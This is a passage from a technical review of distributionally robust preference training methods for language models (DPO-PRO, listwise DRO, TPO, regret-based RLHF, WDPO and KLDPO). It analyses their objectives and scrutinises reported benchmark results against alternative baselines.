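Training then uses the ordinary DPO gradient with $p$ in place of $q$. The worst case for a pair doesn't depend on other pairs, so even a small batch gives an unbiased gradient, and the extra computation is negligible. Kim and colleagues justify this gradient with Danskin's theorem. Their proof assumes that the worst case is unique, but it isn't when both labels have the same loss, as they do for every pair at the start of training. This does little harm here. At $q=0.8$, for example, the gradients at both ends of the range push the model towards the first response.

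For a pair with $q=0.8$, the ordinary training loss is lowest when the model gives the first response 80%, while the DPO-PRO loss is lowest at 67%. For pairs closer to an even split, the adversary can push the preference past 50%, and the loss is then lowest when the model favours neither response. At $\rho=0.1$ this applies to every pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65, so those pairs don't push the model away from its reference.

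If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the square root is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It therefore needs soft labels, which can come from several people's votes, a reward model's scores, or repeated queries to a language model acting as a judge. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues queried the judge ten times per pair. If the judge has an 80% chance of preferring the first response on each query, all ten answers agree for about 11% of such pairs, and those pairs get no protection. For hard labels, they suggest replacing 1 with a slightly lower number, which gives every pair the same protection.

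### Mixed results for DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues trained a small model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, using preference probabilities from a reward model. They corrupted each probability $q$ by mixing it with its opposite, which gave $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha(1-q)$. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's response beat the dataset's preferred one, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o mini.

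| Method | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at $\alpha=0.6$, but that setting reverses the preferences. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.44, and every probability ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. With $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO's best choice throughout that range is to favour neither response. It does better here because it learns almost nothing from the reversed labels. At $\alpha=0.3$, where the labels are still right on balance, DPO and Dr. DPO beat DPO-PRO on both measures.

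A further problem is that Kim and colleagues' formula for the Dr. DPO baseline has the opposite sign from the published method, so it gives more weight to high losses instead of less. If their code follows the formula, they compared DPO-PRO with something closer to KLDPO.

DPO-PRO was also tested on a model trained to write rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get calls from health workers. It won 35.3% of comparisons with clean labels and 63.9% with noisy labels ($\alpha=0.3$), while DPO fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Robustness could explain a smaller fall for DPO-PRO, but not a win rate that nearly doubles when the labels get worse. The win-rate measurements may be very noisy.

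### Sorting instead of searching

Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have about 3.6 million, so checking every ranking quickly becomes impractical. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that sorting finds the worst ranking.

Their adversary can move up to $\rho$ of the probability, measured by total variation, from the recorded ranking $\sigma^\star$ to other rankings. It does best by moving all of it to the ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

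$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^\star)+\rho\max_\sigma\ell(\sigma).$$

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Each response has a score $g$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. The top place goes to a response with probability proportional to $e^g$, the second place goes to one of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The loss of a ranking is

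$$\ell(\sigma)=-\sum_{i=1}^K g_{\sigma_i}+\sum_{i=1}^K\log\sum_{j=i}^K e^{g_{\sigma_j}}.$$

The first sum is the same for every ranking. Swapping two neighbours changes only one term of the second sum, the term for the responses that remain after the first neighbour is placed. If the lower-scoring neighbour goes first, the higher-scoring one is still in that term, so the loss is higher. Repeating such swaps sorts the responses from lowest score to highest, which is therefore the worst ranking.

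Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the labellers ranked them in that order. The recorded ranking has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse has a loss of 3.72. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust loss is 1.02. Unlike DPO-PRO, this method works with hard labels, because total variation lets the adversary give weight to a ranking that nobody recorded.

For log-linear models and a fixed set of responses, the objective is convex, and Wu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the current model generates the responses during training, the objective is no longer convex. For that case, they prove convergence to a nearly stationary point, with a bound that grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of responses. Going from two responses to four multiplies the bound by at least 64.

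In their experiments, when the training rankings were corrupted, the adversary helped only at a small radius. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on lists of four responses, after moving a worse response to first place in every training ranking. At $\rho=0.05$, the model's rankings had a correlation of 0.146 with the correct ones, compared with 0.103 for the same loss without an adversary. At $\rho=0.10$, the correlation fell to 0.076. With clean labels, the robust loss at $\rho=0.05$ did slightly worse than the ordinary one, scoring 0.347 compared with 0.362.

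The results were better when the model generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred one on 28.9% of prompts at $\rho=0.05$, compared with 23.8% without an adversary. With two responses per prompt, the figures were 27.7% and 25.0%, so just over half of the gain remained without longer lists.

### TPO: three small problems in place of a large one

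Jian and Yang let the adversary change more than labels, but they split its choice into parts that it can solve separately. Their method, TPO, keeps the pairs of responses fixed and sets separate limits for user groups, prompts and labels. Since no limit depends on how much of the others the adversary has used, the maximum over the whole set becomes three nested maxima:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{\text{prompts}}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\text{labels}}\ \ell\Big].$$

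Here $\omega_g$ is the weight on group $g$. The innermost problem has an exact formula. In terms of the margin $m$, the DPO loss is $\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, and reversing the label adds $m$ to it. If the adversary reverses the label with probability $\epsilon$, the expected loss is $\varphi(m)+\epsilon m$. When $m$ is positive, the adversary uses its full allowance $\rho$. When $m$ is negative, the model already ranks the pair wrongly and a reversal would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The robust loss is therefore

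$$\varphi(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

The listwise formula gives the same result for two responses.

This penalty changes what the model aims for. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never has a reason to stop widening it. For positive margins, the slope of the penalised loss is $-1/(1+e^m)+\rho$, which is zero at

$$m^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.1$ the target margin is $\log 9\approx2.2$, at which the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%. At $\rho=0.01$ the target is 4.6, and at $\rho=0.5$ or above it is zero.

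For positive margins, the penalised loss equals $(1-\rho)\varphi(m)+\rho\varphi(-m)$. This is the loss used in label smoothing, an older technique that trains the model as if each label had a fixed chance of being wrong. The two losses differ only on pairs the model ranks wrongly, and they have the same target margin. Comparing TPO with label smoothing would therefore test this part of TPO better than comparing it with ordinary DPO.

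To perturb a prompt, the adversary adds a vector $\delta$ to its token embeddings and incurs a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. This is the dual form of a Wasserstein set with a fixed penalty coefficient $\gamma$. TPO applies the same $\delta$ to the reference model's input, so the adversary correctly gains nothing from the perturbation at the start of training.

The group weights must stay within a total variation distance of $\rho^\omega$ from the training proportions. Suppose 70% of the data comes from a group with a loss of 0.4 and 30% from a group with a loss of 1.2, so the average loss is 0.64. With $\rho^\omega=0.1$, the adversary can change the proportions to 60% and 40%, which raises the loss to 0.72. Without this limit, group DRO would put all the weight on the second group, and the loss would be 1.2.

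### TPO alternates gradient steps after all

Each round of TPO draws a batch from every group and then does the following:

1. For each example, start with $\delta=0$ and take one or more ascent steps on the label-penalised loss minus the penalty on $\delta$. If a step takes $\|\delta\|^2$ above $2\rho^X$, project it back, where $\rho^X$ is the radius for prompts.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's average loss at the changed prompts and $\eta$ is a step size. Then project the weights back into their allowed set.
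3. Hold $\delta$ and the group weights fixed, and take a descent step on the model.

This is the alternating method that Xu and colleagues said they could not apply directly to their own objective. TPO can use it because its adversary consists of a vector for each prompt, a short list of group weights, and a label choice with an exact formula. The method also works in a single pass over the data, because each time TPO draws an example it recomputes $\delta$ from zero, and it updates the group weights with every batch.

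The prompt search is much weaker than the formula suggests. In their main experiments, Jian and Yang took one ascent step per example, with a step size of 0.001. The penalty's gradient is zero at $\delta=0$, so $\gamma$ doesn't affect that step. The radius matters only if the step goes beyond it. The smallest limit they tried allows a distance of about 0.014, so the gradient norm would have to exceed about 14. Below that, the step size is the only one of these settings that affects how far the adversary moves each prompt, much as the learning rate mattered more than the temperature in P-DRO.

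Jian and Yang's convergence theorem applies to log-linear models and assumes exact solutions of the inner and outer problems at a fixed $\gamma$, so it doesn't cover this algorithm. Under these conditions, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. To halve that bound, a developer needs about 16 times as much data from that group, which is usually the hardest to recruit.

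The computation is manageable. For a model with 1 billion parameters on two GPUs, group weights added about 3.5 minutes to ordinary DPO training, the prompt search added another 10 minutes, and the label penalty added about one.

### Small changes everywhere, or a large change in one place

Kim and colleagues claim that their method is less conservative than robust DPO over the whole data distribution because it changes only the labels. The four comparisons from earlier support this when the adversary has a separate limit on each pair. The Wasserstein adversary that could reverse 10% of the labels in total concentrated on the first comparison and raised the average loss from 0.825 to 0.976. TPO's label adversary can reverse at most 10% of the label on each comparison, which raises the average loss only to 0.880.

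The lower figure comes from leaving out concentrated shifts. Suppose 10% of prompts are about stress at work, and future users reverse the labellers' preference on those prompts but agree with them on everything else. An adversary with a total allowance of 10% can make this change, but one limited to 10% on each pair can't, because the preference on the stress prompts reverses completely. To cover this shift, a developer would have to set $\rho=1$. But the target margin is zero whenever $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, so the model would learn nothing from any of its labels.

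DPO-PRO has the same difficulty. Covering a change in preference from 80% to 20% on a single pair requires a radius of 2.25. At that radius, for every pair with $q$ between about 0.08 and 0.92, the model does best by favouring neither response. Limiting the adversary on each pair therefore suits unreliable labels much better than real changes in taste. TPO's group weights can help with a change in taste, but only if some group in the training data already has the new preference.

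Label-only sets also leave out prompt changes. Seegmiller and Preum's 73% loss rate for mismatched models suggests that these changes can matter a good deal. TPO includes prompt changes, but only as small movements in embedding space, and Jian and Yang acknowledge that these may not capture every real variation.

In return, some of the radii become much easier to interpret. TPO's label radius is the largest share of people whose preference on a pair might reverse, and its group radius is the largest change in the mix of users. A developer could estimate both from a survey, whereas KLDPO's temperature has no such meaning.

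### Uncertain rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an adversary can change the reward model's scores instead of the labels. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for each response as a random variable with distribution $p$, which might come from an ensemble of reward models. The adversary picks another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward low, with a charge of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from $p$. The result is an effective reward,

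$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the KL formula from earlier with the signs reversed, because the adversary now lowers rewards instead of raising losses. The worst-case distribution is proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Training can use $\tilde r$ in place of the usual reward, so there is no separate adversary to update. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the penalty that keeps the language model near its reference, although they note that the two could differ.

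Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response $1$ and the other two score it $-1$, for a mean of 0.6. If the rewards were normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula would simplify to $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Other researchers already used this expression as a rule of thumb, with an adjustable coefficient on the variance. The table compares the full formula with the simplified one.

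| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

The exact value approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score, $-1$, as $\beta$ shrinks. The approximation can fall below every score in the ensemble, as it does in the last row.

A small ensemble has the same bias as a small batch. If a developer trains only three reward models and each has a 20% chance of giving the low score, about half of such ensembles contain no model that gives it, and the effective reward is then 1 at any $\beta$. In a paper with no experiments, Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, but they calculate that with five models even the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

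The ensemble's spread of scores also has to reflect the uncertainty that matters. If all the reward models were trained on labels from people who prefer comforting answers, they may all score comforting answers above practical ones. The adversary can only choose scores within that spread, so it can't represent users who want practical advice.

### Regret instead of the worst reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) lets the adversary change the learned rewards directly, without an ensemble. For each prompt, the absolute values of these changes can add up to at most $\delta$. The model also minimises its largest possible regret instead of maximising the lowest possible reward. Regret is how much more reward the best policy would have earned if it had known the true rewards.

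If the model gives response $i$ probability $\pi_i$ and the learned reward is $\hat r_i$, the worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The adversary's best move is to add all of $\delta$ to the response with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. This tends to be a response with a high learned reward that the model rarely gives.

Suppose a comforting answer has a learned reward of 1.0, a practical answer has 0.8, and $\delta=0.5$. The table compares three policies.

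| Policy | Chance of comforting answer | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the learned reward | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximise the lowest possible reward | 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 70% | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The second policy treats the two answers equally, although the reward model scores one higher. The regret policy still hedges, but it gives the higher-scoring answer more often. Wang and colleagues show that the regret policy approaches the first policy as $\delta$ shrinks and a uniform distribution over all responses as $\delta$ grows. A language model that sampled uniformly from all possible responses would produce gibberish, so $\delta$ has to stay small enough for the learned rewards to influence the policy.

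In training, the adversary in effect adds a bonus of $\delta$ to the response it picks. Finding that response exactly would require checking every possible text, so the algorithm uses a smoothed maximum, estimated from responses the model already generates during training. The algorithm needs no samples from any other distribution and only small changes to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

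In the experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for maximising the lowest possible reward. This is good evidence that regret is the better objective when a reward model is unreliable. The experiments didn't test a change in users' preferences, although the uncertainty set can include one. In the example above, adding 0.5 to the practical answer's reward makes it the better of the two. The model would then give practical advice 30% of the time, but only if it already wrote such answers often enough for them to appear among its samples.

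## Do the resulting models hold up when preferences shift?

In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues found that their Wasserstein and KL methods, WDPO and KLDPO, usually did better than ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells also found that both did better than DPO, while Jian and Yang found that WDPO did better on one small model and worse on another. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the adversary, because many of the results would look much the same if the robust methods had only changed the model less during training.

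### Training for fear, testing for anger

The most direct test uses short social-media texts labelled by emotion. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 to score a text from 0 to 1 on each of five emotions, and another copy to write such texts. Given the first four tokens of a text, the second copy wrote two continuations. The Bradley-Terry model then supplied the label, using the reward

$$r_\alpha=\alpha\cdot\text{anger}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fear}.$$

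The training labels used $\alpha=0.1$, so they mostly rewarded fear. The test rewards ranged from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$, where only anger counts. DPO scored highest near $\alpha=0.1$ and fell as $\alpha$ grew. KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly steady and beat DPO once the reward shifted towards anger. A second version, which multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them, gave the same pattern.

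Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment, but had the model write 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds instead of learning from a fixed dataset. On 64 test prompts, WDPO and KLDPO did only modestly better than DPO under the shift. The robust versions of REBEL, which fits reward differences by squared error, did better, and the chi-squared version was the steadiest.

A reward that stays steady as $\alpha$ changes is easy to misread. For any one model, the average reward changes linearly with $\alpha$, from its average fear score at $\alpha=0$ to its average anger score at $\alpha=1$. If DPO produces a model that averages 0.7 for fear and 0.3 for anger, its reward is 0.66 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.34 at $\alpha=0.9$. A model that averages 0.5 for both gets 0.5 at every $\alpha$. It may have learned to write texts that are both fearful and angry, or it may have learned very little and still write much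 as it did before preference training. Both papers plot robust and non-robust methods but not the starting model, so readers can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

The test also suits reweighting unusually well. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so two texts can differ in reward by at most 1, and Bradley-Terry then gives the better text at most a 73% chance of being preferred. For example, a fearful text (0.9 for fear, 0.1 for anger) has a 65% chance of being preferred to an angry one with the scores swapped at $\alpha=0.1$, and a 35% chance at $\alpha=0.9$. The KL divergence between those two label distributions is only about 0.2. About a third of the training labels on such pairs favour the angry text, so the adversary has plenty of examples to upweight. It would have far fewer with a population that preferred comfort to practical advice 95% of the time.

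### Qualities that the labels left out

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and they labelled the preferences using the equally weighted sum of two ArmoRM scores. They did this for three pairs of qualities, trained for four epochs (passes through the data), and scored each model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall rating. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs.

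One of the three pairs was correctness and helpfulness, which are also test measures, so the robust methods did better even where nothing had shifted. A robust objective should normally do somewhat worse than a non-robust one on the training distribution, as it did in the emotion test. For WDPO, a plausible explanation is that four epochs of DPO had overfitted the labels and that the gradient penalty prevented some of this. KLDPO's lead is harder to explain. Its temperatures of 1 and 5 hardly reweight the data, so chance or some other difference between the runs may account for much of the lead.

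Sahu and Wells found the same ranking on 128 test prompts. DPO and REBEL did worst on the qualities left out of the labels, WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL did best. In both papers, the test scores come from the reward model that produced the labels. A response that ArmoRM scores well for correctness will probably also score well for helpfulness, so a quality left out of the labels may not be very different from those in them.

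### What a leaderboard can measure

The largest reported gains are on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six standard tests. For each training prompt, Xu and colleagues had the model write ten responses and paired the one ArmoRM rated highest with the one it rated lowest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at $\tau=0.01$ raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, from 0.62 to 0.75. The score on hard competition mathematics rose from 0.03 to 0.22. The score on MuSR, a set of questions about long stories, fell from 0.44 to 0.36, mostly because of lower scores on questions about where characters think objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and how to allocate people to tasks (0.35 to 0.28).

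These tests don't include any change in what people prefer. ArmoRM supplied all the training labels, and most of the test questions have right answers that don't depend on the user. A model could answer them all correctly and still comfort people who want practical advice.

The leaderboard can also measure how much ability a model loses during preference training. The DPO model solved 5% of the hard prealgebra problems, while the KLDPO model solved 41%. A model that scores 50% on the leaderboard's mixed reasoning tasks but fails nearly all the prealgebra problems has probably lost a specific ability, perhaps that of stating its final answer in the form the test expects. Longer training lowered DPO's IFEval score from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. Xu and colleagues' table compares only trained models, so it doesn't show whether KLDPO improved on the starting model or just damaged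 it less than DPO did.

### A stronger DPO baseline

Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and ran the same six tests. They also used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst responses, but took their prompts from UltraFeedback, trained for one epoch instead of two, and set $\beta$ to 0.1 instead of 0.01. The table compares the two sets of results, in per cent. The KLDPO column is for $\tau=0.01$ and the TPO column is for a label radius of 0.005.

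| Test | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR (long stories) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
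| Average | 36.8 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

The second DPO model scores within three points of KLDPO on every test, including MuSR, where both score low, so KLDPO's large gains and its one large loss nearly disappear against this baseline. The two papers used different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that most of the 8-billion-parameter result reflects a DPO run that went badly, and that different training settings could have avoided the problem without an adversary.

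The 3-billion-parameter model fits this explanation less well. Xu and colleagues report an IFEval score of 55 for DPO and 74 for KLDPO at $\tau=0.005$. Jian and Yang got 61.5 from plain DPO and at most 65.6 from TPO, so KLDPO keeps a clear lead on IFEval. On MATH, KLDPO scores 19, below the 21.4 of Jian and Yang's DPO model.

WDPO's small advantage on the leaderboard disappeared when other researchers ran it. For 1-billion-parameter models, Xu and colleagues' scores average 29.2 for WDPO at its better setting and 28.3 for DPO. Jian and Yang got 28.0 for WDPO and 28.3 for DPO, and WDPO lost 3.4 points on IFEval, where it had previously gained. Dr. DPO, which gives high-loss examples less weight instead of more, had the highest average in their comparison at 28.95, and TPO averaged 28.77. If methods that reweight the data in opposite directions can both beat DPO, a good leaderboard score is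 weak evidence for either direction.

### A test with human choices

Of these researchers, only Sahu and Wells tested WDPO and KLDPO on human preferences. They trained Llama models on ArmoRM's preferences and tested them on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between two assistant responses. A pair counts as a win if training increased the log-odds of the response people chose relative to the one they rejected. The table gives the percentage of wins.

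| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL with a Wasserstein set | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| REBEL with a KL set | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL with a chi-squared set | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Every robust method beat its non-robust version at both sizes, which is the most consistent evidence for using an adversary. But the individual gains for DPO are small. WDPO's lead of 1.3 or 1.4 points is within the margins, and KLDPO's lead of 2.0 to 2.5 is only a little outside them. Switching from DPO to REBEL without an adversary helped about as much as adding KLDPO's adversary. REBEL also has more information, since it learns from how much two ArmoRM scores differ, while DPO learns only from which response won.

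This "win rate" is a narrow measure because the model generates no responses in the test, and a tiny increase in log-odds counts as much as a large one. A model could therefore win on 78% of the pairs and still produce responses that people like no better than before.

It is also unclear whether the test involves a shift. According to the main text, Sahu and Wells deliberately kept HH-RLHF out of training. In the appendix, they describe reserving 2% of the pairs for testing and training on the rest, but then refer to training on other sources. If the models did train on HH-RLHF, the table would compare the methods on preferences already used in training.

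### TPO's four shifts

Jian and Yang built the most varied test. They returned to the emotion texts, this time with Llama and with Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Each prompt had eight continuations, of which they kept the best and worst under a reward of 0.2 for anger and 0.8 for fear, dropping pairs that were nearly tied. They then tested each model on four kinds of shift:

- For a shift in groups, they sorted the data into six clusters of similar texts. The largest cluster had 40% of the training data and the smallest 3%, while the test data had equal shares.
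- For a shift in prompts, they replaced at most one word with a synonym, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- For a shift in preferences, they swapped the weights on anger and fear.
- The last test combined all three.

They measured the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, both on average and in the worst cluster. They then ranked seven methods on each measure, with 1 as the best. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, WDPO had an average rank of 3.20 and DPO 5.30. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO ranked better, at 4.15 to WDPO's 5.80. The table shows average accuracy with and without the shift in preferences.

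| Method | Qwen, no shift | Qwen, preference shift | Llama, no shift | Llama, preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 88.3 |

On Qwen, WDPO is two points worse than DPO without a shift and one point better with one, as expected of a robust method. On Llama, it is worse in both cases. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to a point, so neither result is conclusive. Jian and Yang did not run KLDPO on this benchmark.

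A more basic problem is that the shift in preferences barely hurt any method. Anger went from a quarter of fear's weight to four times it, yet plain DPO lost only four points on Qwen and two on Llama. If anger and fear usually favoured opposite continuations, a model trained on the first reward would get most of the new pairs wrong. The two rewards must mostly agree about which continuation is better, perhaps because the worst one is often a cheerful text that scores low on both. A method can therefore do well on this test without handling a reversal like the one in the work-stress example.

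TPO has the best average accuracy in all five conditions on both models, and it also leads on two models with 3 billion parameters. On the two Qwen models, its lead over DPO grew from 0.1 and 1.1 points without a shift to 2.6 and 4.0 points averaged over the four shifts, as expected from a method that protects against shifts. On the two Llama models, its lead fell from 1.8 and 5.3 points to 1.1 and 5.2, so there TPO seems to be a better training method in general. The lead of over 5 points is on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where plain DPO did worse than on the 1-billion-parameter one, possibly because the DPO settings didn't suit the larger model.

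Jian and Yang also tested TPO's parts separately. When preferences changed, the label penalty reached 83.3% on Qwen, while the prompt part, which slightly moves the prompt's embeddings, reached 85.0%. The label penalty should have helped most if each part protected against its own kind of shift, so this again looks more like general regularisation. Raising the prompt part's radius beyond very small values also soon stopped helping, which fits the earlier calculation that a single small ascent step seldom reaches the limit.

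### When reweighting changes nothing

The experiments above used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger network might fit every training label. If a model's loss is below 0.01 on every pair in the dataset, no reweighting of those pairs can raise the expected loss above 0.01. The robust objective then has almost nothing left to improve, however badly the model does with new users. Sagawa and colleagues met this problem when they introduced group DRO. Their networks fitted all the training data but still did poorly on new examples from the rarest groups, and reweighting helped only when combined with early stopping or a stronger penalty on large parameters.

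Preference training usually stops well before a model has fitted every label, so reweighting can still matter in runs of one or two epochs. The emotion experiment is harder to explain this way because Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 40 epochs. KLDPO and DPO still produced different models, so the weights evidently had some effect. Randomness in the labels may have helped, since GPT-2 would have had to memorise individual pairs to fit them all. But if reweighting works only when training stops early, some of the benefit may come from the early stopping itself.

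A second objection applies even with unlimited data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that robust training with sets such as KL and chi-squared can return the same classifier as ordinary training. In the simplest case, each example counts as either right or wrong. The adversary then moves weight from the right answers to the wrong ones, and for a given radius, the amount it can move depends only on the error rate. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1, an error rate of 20% becomes 33% in the worst case, and 30% becomes 44%. The classifier that makes fewer errors on the training distribution also makes fewer in the worst case, so ordinary and robust training choose the same one.

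The DPO loss also depends on how confident the model is, so the robust objective can change a preference model, but it can't reverse its preferences. If 65% of labels favour the fearful text over the angry one, a model flexible enough to treat each pair separately does best against the adversary by preferring the fearful text less strongly or favouring neither, never by preferring the angry one. Weakening preferences in this way improves pairwise accuracy, which is what Jian and Yang measure, very little.

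Unlike a classifier, a language model writes its own responses, so when it is unsure whether a user wants comfort or practical advice, it can offer both in one answer. Reweighting could encourage such answers if the training pairs include some, and this is probably the strongest argument for applying the method to preferences. In the emotion test, a flat curve would be good evidence of this effect if the texts turned out to be both angry and fearful.

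Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the adversary to reweighting whole categories of examples. The closest test on preference data is the version of TPO that uses only group weights. Its average rank was 5.25 on Qwen, almost the same as DPO's 5.30, and 3.50 on Llama, compared with 4.15 for DPO. However, the groups were clusters of similar texts, and there is no particular reason to expect people's preferences to differ between them.

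Kim and colleagues raise nearly the opposite concern, that an adversary free to change prompts and responses will put weight on very unlikely ones and slow down learning on realistic ones. The worry is reasonable for Wasserstein sets but applies less to KLDPO, which only reweights the data. They didn't run WDPO or KLDPO, so their experiments don't test the claim.

### High losses and wrong labels

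The most practical objection is that the examples with the highest losses may have the wrong label. Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels in the emotion data and tested on clean labels. For TPO, they used only its label penalty. When they reversed pairs at random, rDPO, a version of DPO designed to correct for random label errors, did best, and TPO generally beat plain DPO. When they reversed the pairs with the largest gaps in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at high rates.

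Those results are encouraging for robustness against limited label adversaries, but TPO's label penalty works quite differently from giving more weight to high losses, and the test didn't include WDPO or KLDPO.

The UltraFeedback experiment by Kim and colleagues is less favourable to robust training. They write that DPO-PRO beat the alternatives at every noise level when a reward model judged the responses, but at 30% noise the average reward was 754 for Dr. DPO, 729 for DPO and at most 713 for DPO-PRO. Given the reversed sign in their formula for Dr. DPO, even Dr. DPO may have given high losses more weight.

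KLDPO's best leaderboard results came from very strong reweighting on unusually clean labels. Each pair set the best of ten responses against the worst, as scored by a single fixed reward model, so a high loss usually meant that the model being trained had not yet learned that preference. Human labels are noisier, and none of these papers reports training KLDPO on them with reweighting that strong.
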